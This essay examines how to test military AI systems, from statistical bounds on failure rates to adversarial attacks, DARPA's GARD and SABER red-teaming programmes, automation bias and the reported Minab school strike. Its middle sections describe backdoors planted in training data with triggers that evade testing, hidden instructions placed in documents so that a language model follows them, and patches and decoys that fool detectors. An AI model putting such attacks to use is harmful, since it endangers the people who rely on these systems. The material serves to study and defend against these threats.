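The zero-failure bound ignores everything engineers knew before the test. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* raised this objection to Kalra and Paddock, arguing that nobody would develop a car without taking many safety precautions, so a more realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence people already have.

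Bayesian statistics can show how many successful tests are enough. The engineer starts with a prior, which states how probable each possible failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. Few engineers can justify a complete prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%". The method uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the least support to the claim that the system is reliable enough.

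Suppose that the claim is a failure rate of no more than 1%. The least favourable prior puts an 80% chance on a rate of exactly 0.1%, and a 20% chance on a rate just above 1%. After n successes, the odds that the claim is true are:

(0.8 × 0.999^n) ÷ (0.2 × 0.99^n)

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after 173 successes. The zero-failure bound requires 299, so the prior shortens the test by about 40%. The reduction is similar for a much longer test. If we start with 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in ten million, we need 1.7 million trials instead of 3 million to show that it is below one in a million.

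If the engineer's prior confidence is only 50%, the number of successes needed rises to 326, because the method makes the least favourable assumption about the other 50%. If the engineer is 80% confident only that the failure rate is below 1%, the same figure as the claim, no number of successes will raise that confidence. The least favourable prior then puts the rate either at 1% or very slightly above it, and no feasible test can distinguish the two.

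*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make road testing feasible for an engineer who starts with fairly high confidence. That is right, but most of the engineer's final confidence then comes from that starting confidence, not from the tests. Someone who begins 95% sure of the claim needs no test to be 95% sure. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about a system required to have even odds of running a million hours without failing. After a test of only 1,000 hours, an observer can believe the system meets that requirement only if they already believed it at the start.

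An assumption that the prior is well founded has now replaced the missing data. The developers' record might support that assumption. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all of n similar projects succeeded, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Three successes out of three would justify 80%. But someone must have established that each earlier detector met its reliability target. The calculation also assumes that the new project is like the old ones, so a record of building detectors for the desert would be poor support for one that has to work in snow.

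Incomplete records can also undermine the method. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that show when a classifier failed but not whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that even assessors who try to interpret such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Simulating the rare cases

If failures are concentrated in rare conditions, testers can use a simulator to produce those conditions far more often than they occur, and then correct for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose that one image in 10,000 shows a launcher half buried in snow, and that the detector misses 20% of these launchers. Random sampling would then turn up one such miss per 50,000 images on average. If testers instead simulated 1,000 images of half-buried launchers, they would see about 200 misses. Multiplying that 20% miss rate by 1/10,000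 gives the same overall rate of one miss per 50,000 images.

Testers make up for the missing data by assuming that the simulated scenes are as difficult as real ones and that they know how often the real ones occur. If the detector misses 60% of such launchers, and they are three times as common as the testers thought, the true rate is nine times their estimate. (All these figures are invented.) Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically depend on validated models, among other demanding inputs.

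To validate this simulator, testers need real images of half-buried launchers. Three hundred, collected on purpose, would give a fair idea of whether the detector really misses 20% of them. A random sample would have to contain 3 million images to include that many. Rare-event simulation therefore greatly reduces the number of images needed to test any condition that testers can name and photograph, but it doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought to put in the simulator. The National Academies committee recommended that the Air Force invest in synthetic data, partly to cover cases for which real data are scarce, and described developers adding new cases to simulators as they met them in operation.

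### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass-or-fail test discards information about how close the model came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question safely on one attempt and harmfully on another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) measures the chance that a given query produces a particular bad output, called its elicitation probability. For many queries, this probability is below 1% but not zero. Much of the risk in use comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the paper tracks how the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows. The 99th percentile indicates the highest probability to expect among 100 queries, and the 99.99th percentile indicates the highest to expect among 10,000.

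Suppose that testers show a vision-language model pictures of ambulances and measure the chance that it answers "launcher" for each one. In this invented example, the highest chance is 1 in 100,000 among 100 pictures and 1 in 1,000 among 10,000 pictures. Asking about each of the 10,000 pictures once would almost certainly produce no errors, giving an upper limit of 0.03% on the error rate. But the highest chance rose a hundredfold when the number of pictures did. If that trend continues, the testers can estimate from these 10,000 pictures that the worst of a million would have a 1 in 10 chance of producing the error.

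Extrapolation assumes that the trend continues beyond the tested range, and that the pictures in use come from the same source as the pictures in the test. Butler and Finelli objected to similar extrapolation from the trend of bug fixes. They argued that a model of failures can be accurate at moderate reliability and wrong at very high reliability, and that experiments can't reveal this in advance. The objection is weaker when the extrapolation is short, because testers can check it. For example, they can forecast from 1,000 pictures to 10,000 and see whether they were right. Extrapolating from 10,000 to a billion would be much harder to defend. A forecast based on pictures of ambulances in daylight also can't account for a new type of ambulance or a later change of camera.

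### Allowing for a range of conditions

Testers who don't know the operational profile can work with a range of profiles and report the worst result. Suppose the detector fails 2% of the time in clear weather and 30% in snow, and forecasters expect between 10% and 60% snow. The overall failure rate then lies between 4.8% and 18.8%, and a cautious commander plans for 18.8%. This assumes that the true profile lies within the range. If the campaign has 80% snow, the rate is 24.4%. Allowing for any amount of snow raises the limit to 30%, which is safe but may be too pessimistic to help anyone decide.

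That calculation changes only the mix of conditions already in the test. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) also changes the data. Testers choose a property of the whole dataset, such as average brightness, and set a new value for it. The method then finds the closest dataset to the original that has this value. Closeness is measured by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of data into the other. For brightness, the method adds the same amount to every pixel of every image. Testers repeat this for a series of values and watch how the model's answers change.

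This keeps the altered data close to the original but does not make them realistic in every way. Real dusk lengthens shadows and hides some objects more than others, and a uniform change in brightness does neither. The closest dataset with a given brightness may also not be the one that would harm the detector most. The method measures how far the predictions move. It cannot calculate accuracy, as Monteiro and Loubes acknowledge, because the altered data have no true labels. Testers could reasonably keep the old labels after a change in brightness, since a launcher in a darker picture is still a launcher, but not after a change that might turn one kind of object into another.

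Even a carefully chosen range of test conditions is based on records of past events. Those records may be a poor guide if an opponent learns that the detector fails in snow and waits for snow before moving his launchers.

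## What can testing show when an adversary adapts to the system?

An opponent can raise a detector's failure rate without altering the detector. The detector from the previous section fails on 2% of images in clear weather and 30% in snow. If it snows 10% of the time and an opponent moves his launchers in all weather, the detector misses 4.8% of them. If he moves them only in snow, it misses 30%. Testers who sampled past weather at random would have measured the 4.8% correctly, but a commander who relied on that figure would have underestimated how many launchers the detector would miss once the opponent moved them only in snow.

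An adaptive adversary is an opponent who studies a system and changes tactics to defeat it. The operational profile is then no longer a fixed mix of conditions, because the adversary picks the conditions most likely to cause a failure.

### Average error and worst-case error

Testers therefore need a second measure of error. They first define a set of permitted changes, meaning things the opponent could do that leave the right answer the same, such as painting a launcher in any of 20 patterns. Then they can calculate:

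- average error = the share of all combinations of launcher and pattern that the detector gets wrong
- worst-case error = the share of launchers for which at least one pattern makes the detector wrong

Suppose an opponent can paint each launcher in one of 20 patterns, and each pattern hides 5% of launchers from the detector. The average error is 5%. The worst-case error, where each launcher gets the pattern that best hides it, depends on how much the patterns overlap. If they all hide the same launchers, it is also 5%. If no two patterns hide the same launcher, it is 20 × 5% = 100%, because every launcher has a pattern that hides it. To exploit this, the opponent has to know which pattern suits which launcher, so he needs the detector or a good copy of it to practise on. If he has to paint all his launchers alike, he can hide only 5% of them.

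The worst-case error also depends on the set of options tested. Adding a 21st pattern, or allowing nets as well as paint, can raise it but never lower it.

### Why failed attacks prove little

A red team is a group that attacks the system as an opponent would. Suppose one tries 50 patterns on each of 200 launchers and, for 24 of them, finds at least one pattern that hides the launcher. Each success proves a weakness, at least under the conditions of the test. For the other 176, the test shows only that those 50 patterns failed. The worst-case error for the 200 launchers is therefore at least 12%, and it could be far higher if a cleverer red team, or the opponent, found better patterns.

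The zero-failure bound from the previous section doesn't apply to an opponent who adapts. A run of 299 failed attacks bounds the success rate only if those attacks are drawn at random from the ones the opponent will use, and an adaptive opponent will keep the best attack he finds. Automated red-teaming, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has requested, can try many more attacks for the same money, but the result is still a lower bound on the success rate an opponent could achieve.

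Many published defences stopped known attacks but failed when other researchers designed new attacks around them. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, although the inventors had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2023 Air Force study, found that defences built for known attacks are not effective against new ones, and that models often perform worse as they become more robust to attack.

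The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) created a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to find more general defences. DARPA (2019) announced it with the example of a stop sign that someone had altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's summary page, describes the defences that GARD set out to improve on as "effective only against particular attacks". The page gives no figures for how well the new defences worked.

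GARD released a set of tools for testing defences. Its testbed, Armory, lets researchers run a defence against known attacks and vary the scenario (DARPA, 2021). A software library supplies attacks and defences, a dataset of printed patterns supports research on physical attacks, and a collection from Google offers sample defences. In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed defensive technology from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. These tools make it harder to publish a defence after a weak test, but a test in Armory shows only whether a defence withstands the attacks Armory includes.

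### Proving that no attack in a set can work

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a mathematical proof. For a given image, the proof guarantees that no change within a defined set can alter the model's answer, including changes nobody has thought of.

One method protects against an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make a model misread a scene. The software makes many copies of the image, each showing only one narrow vertical strip. The classifier names the object in each copy, and the most common answer wins. Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide and a 19-pixel-wide strip starts at every column, wrapping round at the edge, giving 224 votes. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. If the vote is 170 for "launcher" and 54 for "truck", the patch can at worst change it to 120 against 104, and "launcher" still wins. If the vote is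 150 to 74, the patch might reverse it, so there is no guarantee.

Certification can set an upper limit on worst-case error, which a red team can't. Suppose a classifier's answer is correct and guaranteed not to change under any patch of a given size for 60% of the launchers in a test, and a red team using patches of that size fools it on 12%. The worst-case error for those launchers and that patch size is then between 12% and 40%.

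The guarantee requires the software to run the classifier 224 times per image, and a classifier that works from narrow strips makes more mistakes on ordinary images. According to the National Academies chapter, certified methods have tended to reduce performance, apply only to restrictive cases and need an inordinate amount of computation. But the chapter also quotes work by Hadi Salman and colleagues, who used a newer type of image model to make patch certification faster without a substantial loss of accuracy.

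Physical disguises usually fall outside the set. A camouflage net covers the whole vehicle and changes its outline and shadow, so it is not a small patch. Even a real patch may be too large, because its size in pixels depends on the distance to the camera. A two-metre patch covers 20 pixels in an image with 10 centimetres per pixel, but 40 pixels at 5 centimetres, which is more than the 32 in the example. A plywood decoy isn't a change to an image. If the classifier calls it a launcher, the proof guarantees only that a patch wouldn't change that wrong answer. A proof about the image also doesn't cover a false radar return or a planted report.

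### How each input gives the opponent another way in

An opponent can attack a multimodal system through the scene, the sensors, the training data or the text it reads:

| Threat | What the opponent does | Possible effect on the launcher analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage and decoys | Changes the objects in front of the sensors | The system misses a launcher or reports a fake one |
| Spoofing and jamming | Sends a sensor false signals or drowns out real ones | The radar return shows a vehicle that isn't there, or nothing |
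| Tampered training data | Plants misleading examples before or during training | The model learns an error that helps the opponent |
| Hidden instructions | Places commands to the model in a document or image | The model follows the planted text instead of the analyst's question |

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marks eight points of attack on a typical military system, from the surroundings, through the sensors and the links that carry their data, to the stored data and the model itself. A second sensor adds at least two more, the sensor and its link. Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on AI security had been "overly focused on the model".

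Tampering with training data is especially hard to detect by testing. In a backdoor attack, the opponent plants examples that teach the model to fail when it meets a particular trigger, such as a marking on a vehicle. The model works normally without the trigger, so it passes its tests. If the trigger could be any five-by-five grid of black and white squares, there would be 2^25 possibilities, or about 34 million, before allowing for size, position or colour. The National Academies chapter calls testing all triggers intractable. It recommends protecting the training data and using a runtime monitor, a component that checks the deployed model for problems. Testers can plant a backdoor themselves and see whether the monitor detects the failure. Retraining in the field, which the Air Force needs to keep up with changing conditions, also gives an opponent new chances to plant data.

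Language models and vision-language models are vulnerable to hidden instructions because they process the analyst's question and all the other material as one sequence, with no dependable way to tell a command from a sentence in a captured document. An opponent may therefore be able to attack a model without access to it, by planting instructions in a document that someone will feed to it. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a RAND Corporation study, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) identified 31 classes of weakness in generative AI. They found that developers can only partly patch many of them, and judged training data the greatest overall risk. They also recommended testing at scale, because the same attack may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

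### When a second sensor helps

Whether a second sensor makes deception harder depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose an opponent can fool the camera half the time and the radar one time in ten, both when hiding a launcher and when planting a decoy. If the successes are independent, these are his chances:

| Rule for raising an alert | Hiding a real launcher | Passing off a decoy |
|---|---|---|
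| Camera only | 50% | 50% |
| Either sensor is enough | 5% | 55% |
| Both sensors must agree | 55% | 5% |

A test that only tried to hide launchers would make the "either" rule look excellent, even though the rule makes decoys slightly more effective than they are against the camera alone. An opponent can also defeat both rules with one measure that fools both sensors, such as a decoy with a metal frame. If a fusion model has learned to rely almost entirely on the camera, the opponent needs to fool only the camera.

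*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, RAND, 2022) argues that sensor fusion is a strong defence because attacks are limited to one type of sensor. A printed patch, for instance, has no effect on radar. The argument is convincing for patches but less so for attacks in general, because the report does not test decoys.

The RAND team also warns that fusion can fail without any attack. In 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would not have saved her. The software also reclassified her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, discarding the record of her movement each time. The team recommends software that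 keeps tracking an object even when its label changes. Otherwise, an opponent could deliberately cause the same failure by making the label change repeatedly.

### Are laboratory attacks practical in the field?

The RAND report also makes the fullest case that attacks designed to hide objects are less dangerous than academic papers suggest. The team first attacked a simple image classifier by altering pixels directly. The classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker had an exact copy of the model, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither the design nor the training data and had to build a substitute. Keeping the model secret therefore protected it very little, although the images in this dataset are so alike that a substitute may have been unusually easy to build.

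Physical attacks were much harder. The team designed patches to fool three vehicle detectors, using full knowledge of each. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. They then printed the patches, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone as it drove through high desert. At 100 feet the patches still confused the detectors, which marked the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared. The team estimates that hiding something from a distant aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field.

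The report adds that a patch with a 99% success rate would still leave a moving vehicle visible in one frame in 100, or once every 3.3 seconds in video with 30 frames a second. It states that this assumes errors in successive frames are independent. But such errors tend to cluster, like those in images from a single flight, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

The team also tested cruder methods on two other kinds of input:

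- **Radar:** Simulated metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining on images with reflectors restored it to 56, and real reflectors would also attract attention.
- **Voice recordings:** A carefully calculated disturbance cut the accuracy of speaker identification from 82% to 70%. Simply reducing the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32%, and adding static cut it to 56%, though lowering the volume cut it only to 75%.

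The voice results suggest that testers should try simple tricks before sophisticated ones. RAND's experiments support a narrower conclusion than "attacks are impractical", because they covered only attempts to hide things, not decoys or attacks delivered by hacking. The altitude result is reassuring about satellites and high-flying aircraft, but not about ground vehicles or drones flying below 100 feet, where the patches worked. RAND also argues that defenders can easily retrain a model once they discover an attack, but this depends on someone noticing that the model missed a launcher, a difficulty the report acknowledges.

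The National Academies committee agreed that attacks requiring free access to a model are unlikely to be practical against a well-protected system. It added that attacks developed on a more accessible model may still work on the protected one, and that hacking will remain a primary route to AI components. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise describes cyberattacks on a system's AI components as often more practical than mathematical attacks, provided the attacker can get into the network. For example, an attacker who can replace an image file doesn't need to design an adversarial patch to fool the model.

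### What SABER tests

DARPA's *SABER* describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as largely unknown, because nobody has demonstrated the theoretical attacks in operational settings. The programme is building a red team to try these attacks on ground vehicles and drones that could be in service within one to three years. It lasts 24 months, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

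The first nine-month series of exercises uses a self-driving ground vehicle and the second uses a drone, with four experiments in each. The red team can combine physical objects, hacking, electronic warfare and attacks on the model. It tries to slow the ground vehicle or make the drone's mission fail, so the exercises measure harm to the mission as well as wrong labels. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team must consider effects on several sensors and will work with different levels of access to the target. Comparing results across those levels could show how much protection secrecy gives a real system, which RAND could measure only on a toy system.

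Bastian scores the red team with this formula:

R = 1 ÷ (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack, on a common scale, and the three weights θ sum to 1. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 km/h to 12, so P is 0.6. If T and C are both 0.4, and the weights are 0.5 for P and 0.25 each for T and C, R is 2. If the red team learns to mount the same attack in half the time at half the cost, R rises to 2.5.

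That 25% improvement would beat the programme's 20% target for the third experiment, even though the vehicle is no more vulnerable than before. The baseline comes from the first experiment, when DARPA expects the red team to have little or no capability. Meeting the targets would show that the red team had improved, which is the programme's purpose, but not that it had come close to the worst case. A buyer would learn more from the value of P for each attack, along with the time, cost and access the attack required.

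SABER covers only models that classify or control. It excludes language models and other large generative models, so its results won't show how an opponent could mislead the language functions of a platform like Maven. It also assesses weaknesses but doesn't try to fix them, though the red team will share its findings with the system's developers.

The work is at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve anything they publish. A public list of successful attacks would help an opponent, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how thoroughly the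 red team searched.

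## Do a model's test results hold once people and databases surround it?

A model that informs a commander's decisions is one part of a larger system. Databases supply it with records, other software passes on its output, and people check that output before a strike. Those people may catch the model's mistakes or add their own, and they may check less carefully as their workload or their trust in the model grows. The whole system can therefore be much more or much less reliable than the model, and testing the model alone can't show which.

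The simplest estimate multiplies two numbers:

errors that reach action = model's error rate × share of its errors that reviewers miss

Suppose 5% of the entries that a model puts on a target list are wrong, and reviewers miss 20% of the wrong ones. Then 1% of the entries are wrong but approved, or ten in a list of 1,000. (These figures and the others in this part are invented.)

The estimate holds only if testers measured the 20% on the kinds of error that occur in use. Suppose they measured it by showing reviewers images that the model had misread, which the reviewers caught by looking up each site in a database. If the database itself is out of date, and the model drew on it too, looking up the site will only confirm the mistake:

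| Cause of the wrong entry | Share of all entries | Share that reviewers miss | Wrong entries approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misreads a good image | 4% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Database record is out of date | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Both | 5% | 36% | 1.8% |

The true figure is nearly twice the estimate. Even if the model read images perfectly, more than half of the approved errors would remain.

Workload changes the result too. If a faster model doubles the list to 2,000 entries and the staff stays the same, each entry gets half as much attention. If reviewers then miss 40% of the errors instead of 20%, the list will contain 40 approved errors instead of 10, even though the model is as accurate as before.

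### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias takes two forms, which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick separated in a simulated flying task in 1999. Participants with a good but imperfect computer monitor missed events that it failed to announce, and they followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the monitor noticed more events. In the first kind of error, people take the machine's silence to mean that all is well. Testers can easily overlook this error because the machine gives no wrong answer for anyone to accept.

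In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer. Some then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Participants' choices also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how competent the adviser was said to be.

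The participants were members of the public, so the results don't give a miss rate for trained analysts working through a long list. The results also don't show that a short AI course would make analysts more gullible, because Horowitz and Kahn didn't train anyone; they compared people who already differed in knowledge. But the pattern is a reason to test new users separately from experienced ones, especially on a platform like Maven, which is gaining users quickly.

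People can also trust a system too little. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes earlier DARPA trials of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, where at least one pilot turned his off because he was convinced it would endanger him.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch a model's errors. If a model is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who accepts every entry will also be right 95% of the time. A reviewer who rejects 60% of the wrong entries and 5% of the right ones makes the correct decision in only about 93% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60), but lets through 2 wrong entries per 100 reviewed instead of 5. Testers therefore have to report separately how often reviewers accept right entries and how often they accept wrong ones.

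### Ten battle plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force claimed that in the first round AI made planning seven times faster and made no more mistakes than people did. The second round, held that summer, was the experiment mentioned earlier, in which some of the software's plans would not have worked. Six company teams and one Air Force team wrote software to match weapons and aircraft with targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. The software was therefore about 400 times as fast per plan.

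Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the series, said the plans were unworkable because developers had only two weeks to write the software, and he expected later versions to do better. He also said that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors, such as overlooking the weather, take more expertise to catch than absurd ones.

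Checking the software's plans reduces the gain in speed. If an expert takes five minutes to check each plan (an invented figure), checking ten would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff needed to write their own three. A commander who needs only one good plan could check only the software's first choice, but the benefit depends on how often that choice is sound. Neither account of the experiment gives a failure rate for the software's plans or the staff's.

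The general's figures also compare the software with people, but the exercise compared human-only teams with teams that had the software. The software's speed is little evidence of whether the teams using it made better decisions. A third round was under way in September 2025, and The War Zone reported plans for another in early 2026.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The most detailed recent count is by Drop Site News, which interviewed teachers, parents and first responders. It found that at least 156 people died, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123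 children. Iranian authorities said in March that at least 175 people had died, and the Pentagon has not published a count.

The Pentagon has not released its report either, so its findings are known only through officials, most of them unnamed. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school as a military target. NPR later confirmed the preliminary finding of US responsibility.

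Anyone can check part of this account against satellite images. The building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and later images show public entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike. The mission also reported that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. That judgement concerns the duty to check and does not depend on whether software or a person made the original mistake.

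A Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, cites unnamed sources who say an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, MIDB. The investigation also reports that MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years late. Staff reportedly reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. In July Senator Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon why the school had stayed on the list despite the analyst's warning.

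CNN's sources also said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify old information, but that commanders set them aside to move quickly (relayed in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, so fixed sites like the school remained largely unchecked.

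Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they described as a common human one. A week later, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the site had probably come from a list people had compiled over decades, citing interviews with former officials and others familiar with the campaign. He suggested that AI might have prevented the strike, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school.

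Bloomberg's later investigation drew on more than two dozen current and former officials and put more emphasis on AI. According to NDTV's summary, *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the school went into Maven under the wrong classification, along with other potential targets, and was among those recommended for the first day. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

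The March and Bloomberg accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. Nobody has shown that a model mistook the school for a naval building. A person or an old record could have supplied the wrong label, and staff could then have relied on Maven to catch the error. That would be a form of automation bias in which people stop looking because no warning appears. CNN's account describes a different failure, in which warnings appeared and commanders overrode them. Both failures may have happened, in different software.

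People have made the same mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of outdated maps. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. The case weakens any claim that Minab could have happened only with AI, though it doesn't show that Maven made no difference.

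No one has publicly explained why staff expected Maven to find stale data or why the analyst's note led to no correction. It is unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is also unclear whether anyone requested a software comparison of old and new images of the site, which Albergotti describes as common practice when a reviewer notices something odd.

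Lawmakers say the general reviewing the case submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In mid-October, officials said the inquiry had been almost complete for months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff they intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release.

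### Which tests could have caught a stale record?

An image-recognition test does not show whether the database is current, or whether anyone would send the model a recent image of the site. A vision model could have scored 99% on images of schools and naval buildings without making the Minab strike any less likely.

If testers had taken their answer key from the official target database, they would even have marked a model wrong for correctly identifying the site as a school from a recent image.

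Image recognition may still have been relevant. According to NDTV, the New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images that old at the time of the strike would date from about 2019, but a commercial image from 2018 already showed the painted walls and football pitch. The military's images may have been older than reported or too coarse to show the changes, or someone may have misread them. Better image recognition would have helped with the images the staff already had only in the last case.

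To test the whole system, testers could plant errors in a copy of the target database. They could choose 50 sites that have changed from military to civilian use, restore the old labels and mix those sites into a list of real targets. The usual staff would then work through the list with their usual software, at the pace of a campaign. If they caught all 50 errors, the zero-failure bound from the section on sample sizes would put the share they miss below about 6%. Some of the corrections, like the analyst's note, should be in a tool with no link to the database, and the staff should not know how many errors to expect.

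Testers would also need to see how people respond to warnings. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, says that targeting platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further checks, and treats a failure to configure them properly as a breach of the duty to take precautions. That seems right, but an alert based only on age may not help much. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was over ten years old. If the alert appears on 600 of 1,000 targets and ten of those 600 are wrong (invented figures), reviewers have to check 60 flagged targets, on average, to find each error, and commanders in a hurry will be tempted to dismiss every alert.

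Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly changed its software to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. This directly addresses the reported failure, but it may also encourage staff to check less themselves. A fair test of the change would use the same planted errors with and without the new function.

### Could people review targets at that speed?

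The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. By the White House's count, it struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven and Anthropic's Claude supported that pace. Commanders could ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

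Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to the New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The accounts may differ partly over what counts as suggesting a target, since a model that ranks an existing list has not found anything new.

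The military says that speed helps people decide and that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that the tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The White House said that all 13,000 targets were legitimate military ones. If the preliminary inquiry is right, the school strike contradicts that claim.

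Critics doubt that a final human decision means much at this pace. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British policy institute, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" because people would rely on the machine's answer. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not ensure control. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, also sees a risk that people will cut short their reviews, but he told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

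The number of targets alone doesn't show how much time reviewers had for each one. At 340 targets a day, 100 reviewers working eight hours each could spend over two hours on every target, while a single reviewer working the same hours would have less than a minute and a half. Reviewers can also begin before a war starts. According to Albergotti, military lawyers scrutinise the standing target list, and reviewers look again at each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Sites like the one in Minab should have been the easiest to check, because they don't move and the list existed in advance.

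But Bloomberg's sources said the order for an overwhelming opening attack came in the last days of February, which left less time to finalise the targets. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. At half an hour for each of 1,000 first-day targets, a team of ten would need a little over a week of ordinary working hours, while one person would need more than 12 weeks. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site, and the rules didn't require it.

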